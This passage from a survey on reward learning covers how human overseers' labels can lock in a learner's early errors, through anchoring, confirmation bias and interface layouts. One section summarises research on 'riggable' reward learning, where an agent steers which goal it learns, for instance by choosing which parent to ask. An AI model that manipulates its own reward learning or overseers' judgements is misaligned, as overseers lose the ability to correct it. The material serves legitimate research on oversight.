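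The chance drops to zero if the learner stops asking about an item. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with data on a line. The data lie in four groups that hold, from left to right, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points. The correct labels are minus for the first group, plus for the second, half minus and half plus for the third, and plus for the fourth. The learner has to pick one cut-off and label everything to its left minus and the rest plus. The best cut-off lies just before the second group and gets 2.5% of the points wrong.

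A small random sample may well come entirely from the two big groups. The learner then puts its cut-off roughly halfway between them, inside the third group, and requests labels for the points closest to it, where its predictions are least certain. All its later requests also fall in the third group. The learner settles on a cut-off there and mislabels the whole second group, an error rate of 5%, even if it receives unlimited labels and all of them are correct.

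*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) explains how to avoid this. The learner keeps every cut-off that the labels still allow, and requests a label for any point on which those cut-offs disagree. After a sample from the two outer groups, cut-offs on both sides of the second group remain possible, so the learner still requests labels from that group. Christiano and colleagues used a rough version of this idea, with their three reward models as the only candidates. Another remedy is importance weighting, which gives extra weight to items the learner was unlikely to pick.

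Letting beliefs guide the questions can still be very efficient. In Dasgupta's simplest case, where one cut-off separates the labels perfectly, a learner that halves the remaining range with each question needs about 20 labels, while random sampling needs a million. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) reports a similar result for an idealised agent whose current belief determines which evidence it looks at next. With the right degree of bias, its probability of error falls exponentially compared with that of an agent with only one source of evidence. In both cases, beliefs affect which evidence the agent receives, but the agent interprets that evidence correctly.

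A policy can also cause items to disappear by repeating whatever currently looks best. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when this strategy fails. The learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, always taking the one that looks best on the data so far. It can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a plausible but false set of average rewards that is correct for the option it ranks highest. Suppose a pose that gets halfway to the dot earns 0.5 and one that reaches it earns 1, but an unlucky first sample makes the better pose look like 0.3. The learner keeps producing the halfway pose and earning the expected 0.5, so it never has a reason to try the other again. If it knew in advance that the best pose earns 1, a reward of 0.5 would show that it hadn't found that pose.

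Slivkins and colleagues prove that for any finite set of possible reward functions, the greedy learner reliably succeeds only if no decoy exists. If one exists, the learner has some chance of getting stuck for ever, though that chance may be tiny. Decoys are one possible explanation for the stuck policies in the tests of CLRVis and the groupwise interface.

All of these failures would remain if the same items were laid out neutrally. But a layout can have a similar effect if it puts an item where nobody looks at it. In a cluster of 40 states that includes eight folded poses, an overseer who opens five dots at random misses all eight poses about 31% of the time. If each round repeats the random draw, the chance of missing them three times in a row is about 3%, so the error lasts only if overseers check less and less as the learner grows more confident, for example because the cluster looks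 so tidy that nobody opens it.

### People who misread evidence against a belief

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built the standard economic model of confirmation bias. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta > 1/2$. The person correctly reads signals that support the hypothesis they currently favour, but misreads a conflicting signal as support with probability $q$. The person doesn't know about these misreadings and otherwise updates by the rules of probability, so their belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more signals seem to favour one hypothesis than the other.

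Suppose the wrong hypothesis is ahead. The next signal will seem to support it with probability

$$\theta^* = (1-\theta) + q\theta$$

The first term covers signals that really do point the wrong way, and the second covers correct signals that the person misreads. If $\theta^*$ is below one half, the lead tends to shrink, and the person always abandons the wrong belief in the end. If it is above one half, the lead tends to grow. The chance of ever getting back to level from a lead of $m$ is then $\left((1-\theta^*)/\theta^*\right)^m$, which soon becomes negligible. Lock-in is therefore possible when

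$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

This is the same threshold as for copying in the majority vote, because in both cases, past the threshold, most of the apparent evidence about a wrong belief supports that belief. With $\theta = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, Rabin and Schrag calculate that about 13% of people become certain of the wrong answer after unlimited evidence. For the labellers whose accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, their formulas give 9% from an even start and 26% if the wrong answer begins one signal ahead. If accuracy falls to 20% instead, the 26% rises to 82%.

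Rabin and Schrag hold $q$ constant for simplicity, so the pull in this model doesn't grow with confidence. They conjecture that letting $q$ grow with confidence would lead to similar results. In the averaging model, a constant pull only caused a delay, because the display moved each label by a share of the remaining error and the distortion faded as the estimate improved. A constant pull locks in an error here because a person who only slightly favours A misreads evidence as often as one who is certain of it, so the distortion stays at full strength until the belief changes sides.

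In reward learning, a displayed score that people treat as a number to adjust might behave like the averaging model. A display that only shows which of two answers is better could be closer to Rabin and Schrag's model. It also matters whether training adds new judgments to the earlier ones, as their model does, or lets the latest majority override them.

Lock-in is more likely on difficult tasks. As $\theta$ approaches one half, any misreading preserves almost every early mistake. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, signals are right 55% of the time, the person misreads a third of the signals that conflict with their current belief, and they start out only 60% confident in the wrong answer. That belief becomes permanent in nearly 80% of cases.

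The psychology research that Rabin and Schrag review suggests that $q$ depends on the task. One of their sources found no confirmation bias in simple visual judgments and concluded that the bias requires evidence open to interpretation. Overseers who can see whether a fingertip is on a dot may therefore be harder to mislead than people judging whether an essay is helpful. Early views did matter in an older experiment, in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started from a severe blur identified the pictures, compared with over half of those who started from a light one, although everyone ended with equally sharp images. Those viewers may have ignored later evidence instead of misreading it, but Rabin and Schrag expect that ignoring it would have much the same effect in their model.

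### Confidence that feeds on itself

Confidence can also grow because people count the same evidence twice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models one AI system and $N - 1$ people, all estimating the same number. Each person takes honest but noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the person trusts to degree $\lambda_2$. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, trusting each to degree $\lambda_1$. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views.

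Each pass around this loop multiplies the recycled evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this multiplier is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while evidence from fresh measurements grows only at a steady rate, so the noise in the first few measurements determines the outcome. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust exceed about 0.1. In simulations, every run with a multiplier of 0.9 approached the truth, and every run with a multiplier of 1.1 settled on a false value.

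The result requires that people pass on their inflated confidence and that trust not fall as the crowd grows, although according to the paper, trust does tend to fall. A reward model that gives every comparison equal weight does not meet the first condition, because a confident overseer's answer counts no more than a hesitant one's. The risk would be more relevant to a system that showed people its own confidence and then weighted their answers by how confident they were.

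Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result in which the distortion itself grows with confidence. A user chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. The user's belief about each option is a Beta distribution, described by two numbers that work roughly like counts of past wins and losses. To choose, the user draws a plausible payoff rate at random from each belief and takes the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

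- **Wins always register.** Whatever the user expected, a payoff of 1 looks like a win.
- **Losses register less as confidence grows.** A user who expects an option to win with probability $m$ notices a loss on it with probability at most $C(1-m)^p$, where $p$ is greater than 1. There is also always some chance that a loss passes for a win.
- **Rival options look unlikely to be near-perfect.** The starting loss count for every competing option is above 1. A completely open-minded belief, with both counts equal to 1, doesn't qualify.

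Under these conditions, there is a positive probability that the user will choose an inferior option forever and see every result as a win. The proof uses the product of survival chances described earlier. After $n$ apparent wins, the user's doubt $1 - m$ has shrunk roughly as $1/n$, so the chance of noticing a loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^p$. The chance of trying a rival shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest starting loss count among the rivals. Because both exponents are above 1, each set of chances has a finite sum, and the error has a positive probability of surviving them all.

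In Biechy and colleagues' main simulation, $C$ is 1 and $p$ is 2. A user who expects to win half the time notices a quarter of losses, and one who expects to win 90% of the time notices 1%. The four options paid off 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the users' starting beliefs favoured the first. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users were stuck on the first option. Compared with always picking the best option, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users with the same starting beliefs.

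### From a biased user to an overseer

In this theorem, one biased person chooses the options, receives the rewards and holds the belief. In reward learning, the policy chooses what to show, the reward model encodes the belief, and the overseer only reports whether the result looks good. The mathematics can still apply if the overseer's answer replaces the person's perception and the learner's estimate replaces the person's belief. But the display must then produce the bias that arises within the person in the theorem. As the learner becomes more certain, its display must make overseers less likely to notice failures, and their chance of noticing must fall faster than the learner's uncertainty. The learner must also keep producing the option it rates highest and rarely try the alternatives.

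Ordinary practice breaks some of these conditions. Comparisons always show overseers an alternative, and new overseers don't carry over the previous round's belief. A map like CLRVis's shows which states the learner treats as similar, but doesn't directly show its confidence. A label suggestion with a confidence score comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. The result therefore identifies a kind of loop that can lock in, but gives no evidence that overseers are in one. Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users and language models, not people.

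Their second theorem concerns a simpler bias, in which the chance of misreading a result doesn't depend on belief. Suppose users see 75% of wins as wins and mistake 15% of losses for wins. An option that actually wins 60% of the time then appears to win 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 51%, of the time. These users behave exactly like unbiased users in a world where the option wins 51% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't do better than guessing which kind they are. It remains an open question whether the same is true of bias that depends on belief.

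The parallel for overseers is fairly direct. If 60% of them prefer the folded pose on the learner's display, we can't tell from that figure alone whether they like folded poses or the layout misled them.

Biechy and colleagues avoid this problem for belief-dependent bias by making an option fail several times in a row. Unbiased users abandon the option, while biased users explain the failures away and stay with it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two groups well. The test can fail for the simpler bias, and the researchers warn against inventing outcomes for real people. With overseers, comparing the display with a neutral one avoids the need to invent outcomes.

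### Learners that can influence what they learn

So far the learner has had nothing to gain from preserving its errors. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a learner that can gain from them. Their agent learns its goal while pursuing it, so it may do better by steering what it learns towards a goal that is easy to achieve. In their running example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

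Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent in such a process can act in ways that are worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child will conclude that banking is the right career after asking the mother, and medicine otherwise. Asking her loses a point whichever career is right, but the child still asks, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

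A stricter condition rules out influence altogether. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only uncover facts about the world that already settle the right reward function. In symbols, with $h$ for everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ for a possible world,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the history affects only the agent's view of which world it is in, and the world determines the reward $R$. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, since either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both parents give the same average result, but it is influenceable, because the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the outcome whenever they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable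 process matches, on average, an uninfluenceable one defined over a large enough set of possible worlds.

They also tested the idea in a small grid world. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent with a riggable process avoided asking and went straight to the money. It expected 4.9 points by its own estimate but earned −0.1 under the correct reward. They fixed this by defining the correct reward as whatever the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy of going to ask the mother. An agent trained this way fetched the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

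The same definitions apply to displays. If two policies lead to different layouts, and the layouts lead overseers to teach different rewards on average, the process is riggable, even if the learner never tries to exploit it. The averaging model is riggable with any finite number of labels, although the influence approaches zero as the number of labels grows. The equivalent of the grid-world fix would be to train on the judgments overseers would have given if the learner had played no part in the display. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so RLHF is unlikely to meet their condition in full. In the usual training cycle, however, the reward model that scores the policy stays fixed within each round, so the policy has little incentive to influence the next round.

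### What experiments would need to measure

In these models, whether early errors are corrected or locked in depends on a few measurable numbers. The most useful is the share of overseers who judge an item correctly when the learner's display favours the wrong answer. More labels and labellers help if this share is above one half, but make things worse if it is below one half and training pools all the judgments it has ever received. It takes about 400 judgments to show that a true share of 45% is below one half by two standard errors, and more if the same few people give most of the judgments.

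An experimenter can estimate the pull $a$ of a displayed score by showing the same item beside different scores and dividing the shift in people's labels by the shift in the score. It would also help to check whether the pull shrinks as the displayed score gets closer to the truth, as in the averaging model, or stays the same size, as in Rabin and Schrag's model.

The confirmation trap depends on how quickly overseers stop noticing failures as the learner's confidence rises. An experimenter could measure this by keeping the failures the same and varying only the displayed confidence. Suppose the learner's doubt falls from 20% to 10% to 5%. If overseers notice 40%, 20% and then 10% of failures, noticing is proportional to doubt and the theorem doesn't apply. If they notice 40%, 10% and then 2.5%, noticing falls with the square of doubt, so $p$ is 2 and the trap becomes possible. The experimenter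 could also use interface logs to estimate the chance that someone reopens a misjudged item, and to check whether that chance levels off or keeps falling from round to round.

Experimenters can also measure the strength of the whole loop from training runs. Hardt shows that two retraining steps are enough if the model trains only on new labels and feedback strength is constant. If scores move by 0.4 in the first step and by 0.2 in the same direction in the second, $\beta$ is 0.5. Noise in real labels would make this estimate less precise, and a feedback strength that changes between rounds would make it invalid. The confirmation trap predicts such a change, so experimenters would need to measure the effect on people's judgments separately.

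## Experiments in which labellers see a model's answer

The mathematical models don't specify how strongly a displayed answer influences people's judgments. Psychologists first measured this influence using numbers that carried no information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described how people estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a value they already have and adjusting it, usually too little. In the paper's best-known demonstration, participants watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

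The two anchors were 55 points apart and the medians differed by 20 points, so the pull $a$ was about 0.36. In the averaging model, a pull of that size leaves about 6% of the initial error after 100 labels, compared with 1% when there is no pull.

Unlike a number spun on a wheel of fortune, a model's suggestion usually carries some information, so giving it some weight is often sensible. The most useful figure for measuring lock-in is people's accuracy when the suggestion is wrong, but few studies report it alongside the accuracy of people who saw no suggestion.

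### How far labels move

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and tagged each with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw tags proposed by the language model GPT-4. One group saw them as plain text, another as text with a note that they came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the form.

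In the control group, majorities chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the proposals. Telling people that the tags came from AI therefore made a difference of a few points at most. All five labellers chose a proposed tag 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the tags were already highlighted.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people copied. If every proposed tag were equally persuasive, people would have adopted a little under half of the proposed tags they would otherwise have left out, raising each person's chance of choosing a proposed tag from about 45% to about 70%. In the majority-vote model, copying at that rate would make a majority less reliable than a single labeller who, working alone, is right 70% of the time. But people were unanimous far more often than this calculation predicts, so some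 tags were clearly more persuasive than others. People may have copied plausible tags freely but hardly ever copied absurd ones.

People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggested tags, possibly because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted groups felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group, so they weren't simply careless.

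Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against these labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the tags that apply and proposes few that don't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the test with the open model Llama 3.1, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had changed. A developer who used labels collected this way to measure the progress of a model in training could see high scores while an early error persisted.

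This experiment shows that GPT-4's tags strongly influenced labellers, but not whether they made the labels worse, because the themes have no agreed correct answers. For example, majorities in the control group found the theme of people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while majorities of those shown GPT-4's tags as text found it in 19. The control group may have overlooked the theme, or GPT-4 may define it too broadly.

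An experiment on grammar comes closer to answering that question. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, worked with five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling sentences. The students labelled each word with its part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of dependency. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second reviewed them, while two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, and they had to clear a mark beside every word so that they couldn't approve a label by overlooking it.

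The table shows how often each parser's original output matched the finished labels. A word counted as a match only if both its dependency and the type of dependency matched.

| Parser | Labels written by people | Labels corrected from its own output | Labels corrected from the other parser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against labels written from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against labels people had made by correcting its output. Each also scored slightly higher against labels corrected from the other's output than against those written from scratch, probably because the parsers have some tendencies in common.

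The fifth student then compared the finished versions of each sentence without knowing their sources. Where the versions differed, the student usually preferred the labels written from scratch, in up to 64% of cases. This rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers made, and fell to between 52% and 58% where both parsers had made the same choice. The comparison is slightly biased towards the labels written from scratch, because two people had worked on those and only one on each corrected version. Still, it suggests that anchoring does most harm when it preserves mistakes particular to one program. A display built from a single learner's estimate would expose overseers to mistakes of this kind.

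### Which wrong suggestions people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to suggestions that the researchers know are wrong. They asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

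Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count. If five independent labellers voted, a majority would catch a figure from the wrong year or category about 92% of the time, but an error that depends on the rules only about 18% of the time. People using the same screen could therefore correct one of a learner's mistakes within a round or two and leave another in place for a long time.

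It isn't clear how much of this the suggestions caused, because every participant saw them. People who didn't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without the suggestions. The results for one table support this explanation. The AI's figure for it was correct, but recognising that required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and most people confidently overruled it.

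The experiment also tested whether first impressions of the AI last. For half the participants, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Everyone then saw the same seven tables with the same suggestions, four of them wrong. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the first three figures made no meaningful difference to how many errors people missed later or how many correct figures they rejected.

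Seeing three good suggestions first didn't make people careless about later bad ones, or seeing three bad ones put them on their guard. This counts against one way an early stage of training might have lasting effects. The result may not hold for longer or different tasks. Jacob Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Also, participants who missed the first three errors had no reason to distrust the AI.

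The test concerned the AI's reputation, however, and an early error by a model in training can persist even if the model has no good reputation. The error recurs in each new suggestion about similar items, and people may miss it for the same reason each time. To test for that, the researchers would have had to retrain a model on the answers and show people its next suggestions.

They also varied the effort that disagreement required. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures. They missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66%. Average accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the extra work leads people to miss more of a model's mistakes even when the average doesn't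 change. Many labelling tools also make disagreeing harder than agreeing, since people can accept a draft with one click but have to edit it to disagree.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, much like the payments in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. But among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier, those with more favourable views missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. A team of labellers who all view the technology favourably may therefore miss errors that sceptics would catch.

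### Why some studies find little bias

Some studies of trained or expert labellers report only small biases, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that expertise protects against anchoring. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) concludes that "biases do appear", and its two labellers knew some linguistics but were not linguists. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless lists it among the studies that found no measurable bias in experts.

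The two labellers marked the part of speech of every word in 50 sentences by hand. Later they labelled the same sentences again by correcting a program's output. The researchers used a version of the program that was 96.4% accurate for half the sentences and one that was 81.6% accurate for the other half. The table shows how often each labeller matched the reference labels.

| | By hand | Correcting the program |
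|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, good program | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Labeller 2, good program | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Labeller 1, weak program | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Labeller 2, weak program | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The stronger labeller did no better with the good program and got worse with the weak one, approving mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed a lapse in concentration. The weaker labeller improved with both. The samples were tiny, and the stronger labeller's fall in accuracy from 98.1% to 95.8% is about 12 extra errors in 523 words. The change in the pattern of mistakes is more relevant to confirmation loops. The stronger labeller's errors were fairly random when working by hand, but when correcting the good program, the same person repeatedly marked past participles as adjectives, as the program often did. Accuracy was almost unchanged, but a model trained on these labels would have learned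 the program's mistake more consistently.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) studied nine experts, five in medicine and four in teaching. The experts annotated university students' explanations of a diagnosis, marking steps such as forming a hypothesis and evaluating evidence. Five of the nine saw suggestions from a mediocre model and were told to accept only what they would have marked anyway. They accepted a little over half.

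The experts who saw the model's suggestions agreed with it more than the other experts did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. When the suggestions stopped, the difference almost disappeared in teaching, but in medicine part of it remained, at 0.07 and later 0.04. Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible because an expert with suggestions and one without agreed with each other about as well as two experts without suggestions did.

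That standard is reasonable for a finished dataset, where a small bias matters little if experts already disagree widely. It is less reassuring for a model that keeps retraining, because collecting more labels averages out the experts' individual disagreements but not a bias towards the model's answers that the experts share.

Part of the apparent conflict with Berzak and colleagues therefore comes from what each study compared the shift with. Berzak and colleagues wanted to rank two parsers that were only 0.2 percentage points apart, so a shift of a few points could decide the ranking. Schulz and colleagues compared their shift with the much larger disagreements among experts. The shifts themselves may not have been very different in size. Differences in expertise can't fully explain the conflict, since Berzak and colleagues' students had months of practice at exactly the task on which they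 were anchored.

The studies also average over all items, so the benefit of correct suggestions can hide the harm from wrong ones. A labeller who often makes mistakes can gain more from the correct suggestions than they lose from the wrong ones, as Fort and Sagot's second labeller did.

### Agreement that comes from the screen

Many projects judge the quality of their labels by how often labellers agree. This works reasonably well when people label independently, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But if they all see the same suggestion, they can agree just because they all accepted it. Berzak and colleagues point to an early example from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English. Its labellers agreed on 92.8% of words when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output.

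Late in their study, Schulz and colleagues replaced the shared model with personal ones, each trained on one expert's earlier labels. This change helps to separate the two sources of agreement. Experts who saw suggestions now agreed with one another less than when they had all used the same model. The personal models were also less accurate, but the researchers attribute the drop in agreement to each expert being drawn towards a different model's answers.

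High agreement among labellers can accompany high accuracy if the suggestions they all see are good. But if a model in training shows everyone the same early mistake, agreement would rise along with the number of wrong labels. A project that discarded labels on which people disagreed would be most likely to keep those wrong labels.

### Retraining on the labellers' own answers

None of these experiments used people's answers to retrain the model that made the suggestions. Schulz and colleagues simulated such retraining, but they used final labels that experts had already settled, so the model was never retrained on labels that its earlier suggestions had influenced. Tilman Beck and colleagues did retrain a model on answers from real people who had seen its suggestions, at least for one round.

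Twenty-one social science students read German tweets and decided whether each one mentioned government measures against COVID-19 and, if so, whether it was neutral, supportive or critical. They had no training beyond written guidelines and were divided into three groups of seven. The first group saw no suggested labels. The second saw suggestions from a fixed language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third saw the same model's suggestions in the first round. In the second round, each student in the third group had a personal copy of the model, which the researchers retrained after every ten labels on the expert labels and a growing share of the student's own.

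Each round contained 70 new tweets and 30 control tweets from the expert set, for which the right answers were known. The researchers dropped one student from the third group who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything.

| Group | Accuracy on control tweets, round 1 | Accuracy on control tweets, round 2 | Suggestions accepted, round 1 | Suggestions accepted, round 2 |
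|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.74 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Fixed model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 73% | 72% |
| Retrained model | 0.84 | 0.82 | 68% | 69% |

Over both rounds, accuracy was 0.71 without suggestions, 0.91 with the fixed model and 0.83 with the retrained one. Most of the gap between the last two was already there in the first round, when both groups saw suggestions from the same fixed model, so it probably reflects differences between small groups of students rather than retraining.

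These results count against a confirmation loop that escalates quickly. In such a loop, we might expect each student's labels to drift towards the model, the retrained model to reflect that drift, and students to accept more and more of its suggestions. But acceptance in the retrained group hardly changed. The students also corrected many mistakes. For example, the fixed model treated some tweets as comments on government policy, including one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, apparently just because they contained words like "measures".

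They can't rule out a slower one, or one that affects harder items. The control tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, so its suggestions for them were 97% correct for the fixed group and 94% for the retrained group, or about two and four wrong suggestions out of 60. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would have scored higher than either group's average. The accuracy figures therefore show that good suggestions help untrained labellers, but give almost no evidence of how students handled bad ones. The model was right only 68% of the time on tweets it hadn't trained on, but the researchers had no expert answers for the new tweets the students labelled.

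The design also left little room for errors to build up. Expert labels outnumbered each student's own labels by at least 200 to 70, so even a student who copied every suggestion could change the model only slightly. Only one round of suggestions came from a retrained model.

The acceptance rate is hard to interpret because it would rise if people were adopting the model's mistakes, but also if the model were getting better at predicting their own judgements. The average also hid large differences between students. One accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. The student whose personal model changed least accepted the most, which could mean that this student agreed with the model from the start, or that copying its suggestions gave it nothing new to learn. Tilman Beck and colleagues found no general build-up of bias, but warn that the effect varies between people.

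In the same study, the researchers also trained new models on each group's labels and tested them on the expert tweets. Models trained on labels from students who had seen suggestions did better than one trained on labels from students who hadn't. The researchers conclude that the suggestions had passed knowledge from the expert data to the students, and that the new models then learned it from the students' labels. This helped because the original model was mostly right, but its mistakes could also pass to new models through people's labels.

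### From people to a model and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small human error through a model to a new group of people. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, each array for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

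The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A program that has to give one answer is most accurate if it always chooses "sad", and the researchers' network did that when they trained it on such labels. When they used accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. A reward model that learns the share of people who prefer each option needn't exaggerate in this way, but a policy that always picks the option with the higher score could still act on a slight preference every time.

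A new group of 50 people then did the task. Working alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They next judged 300 more arrays. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and decided whether to change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. They had learned the network's bias and applied it to new arrays. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such shift.

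This resembles lock-in in one respect. Without help, both groups started with a slight bias towards "sad" that shrank with practice. The network had learned the bias from the first group, and its answers brought it back in people who had just lost it. But Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have grown, settled or faded over further rounds. In a real project, reviewers would also see the model's answer while choosing their own, so it would influence them directly, in addition to any habit they had learned.

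A second task allows a rough estimate of the learned part. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, while an algorithm overstated it by about 25 points on average. Over five blocks, people's own estimates rose by about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's error. An accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. In the main version of the task, people worked with both algorithms and said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the measured influence was the same. Asking labellers whether a display affected them is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias.

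### From a suggested answer to an arrangement

All these experiments gave people an explicit answer to accept, reject or learn from. A map that places folded poses beside good ones only implies that the two deserve similar scores, so it probably influences a single judgment less than a suggested label does.

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) asked 54 crowdworkers to sort customer messages into 21 categories. One group saw the categories in alphabetical order. Two other groups saw only the five categories that a model rated most likely, ranked and marked with the model's confidence, and had to click to see the rest. The model's top choice was right 44% of the time for one of these groups and 59% for the other.

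People with either model were more accurate than those without, by 6% overall. The difference between the weaker and stronger models wasn't statistically significant, which Desmond and colleagues take as a sign that people noticed poor suggestions and relied on their own judgment. But the groups were small, and even with the weaker model, the correct category was among the five on screen for 86% of messages. The other 14% would be more revealing, because labellers had to reject every visible option and open the full list. The study also can't isolate the effect of ranking, because the interface hid options and displayed confidence scores as well.

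A weaker cue may be no safer. With a map, a single misjudged group can produce hundreds of wrong comparisons, so even a slight influence on the overseer's judgement could do a lot of damage. An arrangement may also be harder to resist than a stated answer. Sceptics in the emissions experiment did better because they distrusted figures that the screen openly attributed to AI, but an overseer looking at a map may not realise that the layout reflects a model's opinion.

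## Experiments on order and grouping

An arrangement can influence judgments even if it suggests no answer, because people judge an item partly by what surrounds it. Slides for a survey-research course, *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), describe two opposite effects on people who label data. Assimilation moves their judgment of an item closer to the earlier items, and contrast moves it further away. The slides advise showing items to each person in a random order.

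The direction of the effect matters for a confirmation loop. If the learner mistakenly puts a folded pose among excellent ones, assimilation would make the pose look better than it is and hide the mistake, while contrast would make it look worse and help the overseer catch the mistake.

### Groups that share a label

Many labelling tools group similar items so that people can label a whole batch at once. *PEANUT* (2023), a paper on a tool for labelling audio and video, reports that batching speeds up the work. It also warns that people may give every item in a batch the same label without looking closely, because "the AI model thought that they were all similar". PEANUT's batches are neighbouring video frames, which people can check by playing the video.

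In *Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data*, Mousavi, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe Plud, a system in which the learner does form the groups. They built it to sort over a million photographs from a research centre that studies how human bodies decompose. A person sees all the images in one cluster on a single page, clicks on any that don't belong, and gives the rest the label that fits the majority. The first clusters come from the embedding of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Later clusters come from the embedding of the classifier being trained on the person's labels, much as CLRVis uses the reward model's embedding.

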